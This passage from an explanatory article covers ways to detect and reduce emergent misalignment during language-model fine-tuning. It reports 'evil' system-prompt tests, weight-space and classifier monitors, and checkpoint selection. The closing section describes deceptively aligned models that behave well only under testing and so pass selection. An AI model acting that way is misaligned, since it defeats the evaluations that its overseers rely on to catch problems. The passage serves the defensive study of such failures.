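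A model that looks safe at an early checkpoint may have begun to change. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as a system prompt telling the model to be evil. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, closer to the fully trained model (52 to 53 percent) than to the model trained on secure code (21 to 27 percent). The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time under the "evil" prompt, much closer to the secure-code model (36 percent) than to the fully trained model (74 percent).

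### Warning signals inside the model

Testing behaviour at every checkpoint takes time, and it can only detect misalignment that has already appeared. Researchers have therefore looked for signals in the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method by Fierro and Roger (2025) that compares the weight change from fine-tuning, Δ, with a direction *m* in weight space associated with misalignment:

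cosine similarity = (Δ · *m*) / (length of Δ × length of *m*)

The result is 1 if the weights have moved exactly along *m* and 0 if they have moved at right angles to it. A developer could track this number during training without generating any answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the evidence so far covers only models with 7 billion parameters.

*An Emergent Mirage* tested a different signal, a sharp turn in the direction the weights move, which earlier research had reported as misalignment sets in. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each point, they compared the direction the weights had moved over the previous five steps with the direction over the next five. They found one sharp turn, at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match a change in behaviour, and the later phases had none.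 The size of the gradients was no better as a warning.

These results don't refute Fierro and Roger's method, which looks for movement towards a known bad direction rather than a sudden turn. A model could drift steadily towards misalignment without turning sharply. But the experiment shows why a signal that worked in one training run needs testing in others.

The same experiment shows how easily a developer could misread a change in behaviour. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice made the model misaligned again, so the apparently lasting protection had depended on the length of the answers.

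A detector can also work well while giving little advance notice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used a trained classifier to raise an alarm when its estimate of misalignment reached 6 percent. In 24 of 36 held-out runs, both the estimate and the measured rate crossed that threshold. The alarm came before the measured crossing in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, and the average warning was 0.4 steps. The false alarm rate was 2 percent, and all five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold. A developer could use such a monitor to decide when to stop a run, but it would seldom identify which runs will go wrong before they do.

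### Changing the odds for every run

The most dependable way to change an outcome is usually to add training examples in which the competing goals lead to different behavior, such as the randomly placed coins used with the game-playing agents. This makes the intended goal more likely in every run, so developers don't have to spot a bad run in time. However, they must know which goals might compete. Adding the examples midway may also work less well than including them from the start if a model has already settled into a strategy as firmly as the central models in Juneja and colleagues' groups.

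Lowering the learning rate is another option. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default rate, which cut the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 97.7 percent of the coding performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so the result doesn't show how consistent the benefit would be across runs.

### Forking late or averaging models

A developer who wants several candidates can fork one run instead of starting each from scratch. If the fork comes after a fraction *k* of training, producing *n* finished models takes as much compute as *k* + *n*(1 − *k*) full runs.

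| Fork point | Cost of five models, in full runs |
|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 |
| 20% of the way | 4.2 |
| 50% of the way | 3.0 |
| 90% of the way | 1.4 |

Forking a run late in training takes little extra compute, but it helps only if the outcome can still change. If the model has already settled on a bad goal, all five copies will probably share it. For a trait that settles in the first fifth of training, forking early enough to change it saves at most 16 percent of the compute needed for five separate runs. The saving could be much greater for a trait that appears late, as misalignment from insecure code often did.

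Developers can also average the weights of several finished models, but this works only if the models are connected. In the earlier one-weight example, two runs ended at 1 and −1 with almost no error, but their average, 0, is at the top of the error barrier between them. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers may explain why averaging works well for image classifiers but less well for text classifiers.

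Even without a barrier, averaging two runs does not select one run's values over the other's. In the example with two weights, run A slightly favoured truth and run B slightly favoured approval. The averaged model has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so it scores a true but unwelcome answer at exactly zero and has no preference between truth and approval, which is not what the developer wanted from either run.

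### Training several runs and selecting one

Selection requires a test that separates good runs from bad ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 runs are bad, and a test catches 80 percent of the bad runs and never rejects a good one. It rejects 16 bad runs and passes the other 4, along with all 80 good ones. A run that passes then has a 4 in 84 chance of being bad, or about 4.8 percent, compared with 20 percent before the test.

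| Bad runs before testing | Bad among passing runs, test catches 80% | Bad among passing runs, test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 44.4% | 16.7% |

A passing result is therefore much weaker evidence that a run is good when the configuration usually produces bad runs. A second test that also catches 80 percent of bad runs would reduce the 4.8 percent to about 1 percent if its misses were independent of the first test's, but would not reduce it at all if it missed the same four runs.

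Choosing the run with the best score also tends to overstate how good that run is, because its score is partly due to luck. Suppose five runs all have a true misalignment rate of 12 percent, and each gives 400 independent answers. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 10 percent. Testing the chosen run again on new questions would remove this bias.

Selection also doesn't filter out traits that the test can't detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with low overall misalignment rates could still have changed substantially in individual behaviours, and that the rise in deception was particularly consistent. If 10 percent of runs have a hidden trait that is unrelated to the test score, about 10 percent of the passing runs will have it too.

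Selecting runs by testing can favour a hidden trait if it helps a model pass. Suppose that 10 percent of runs are deceptively aligned in Hubinger's sense and always behave well under testing, while the other runs pass 84 percent of the time. Deceptive runs then make up 11.7 percent of those that pass. A stricter test of the same kind would raise that share further, because it would reject more of the other runs and none of the deceptive ones.
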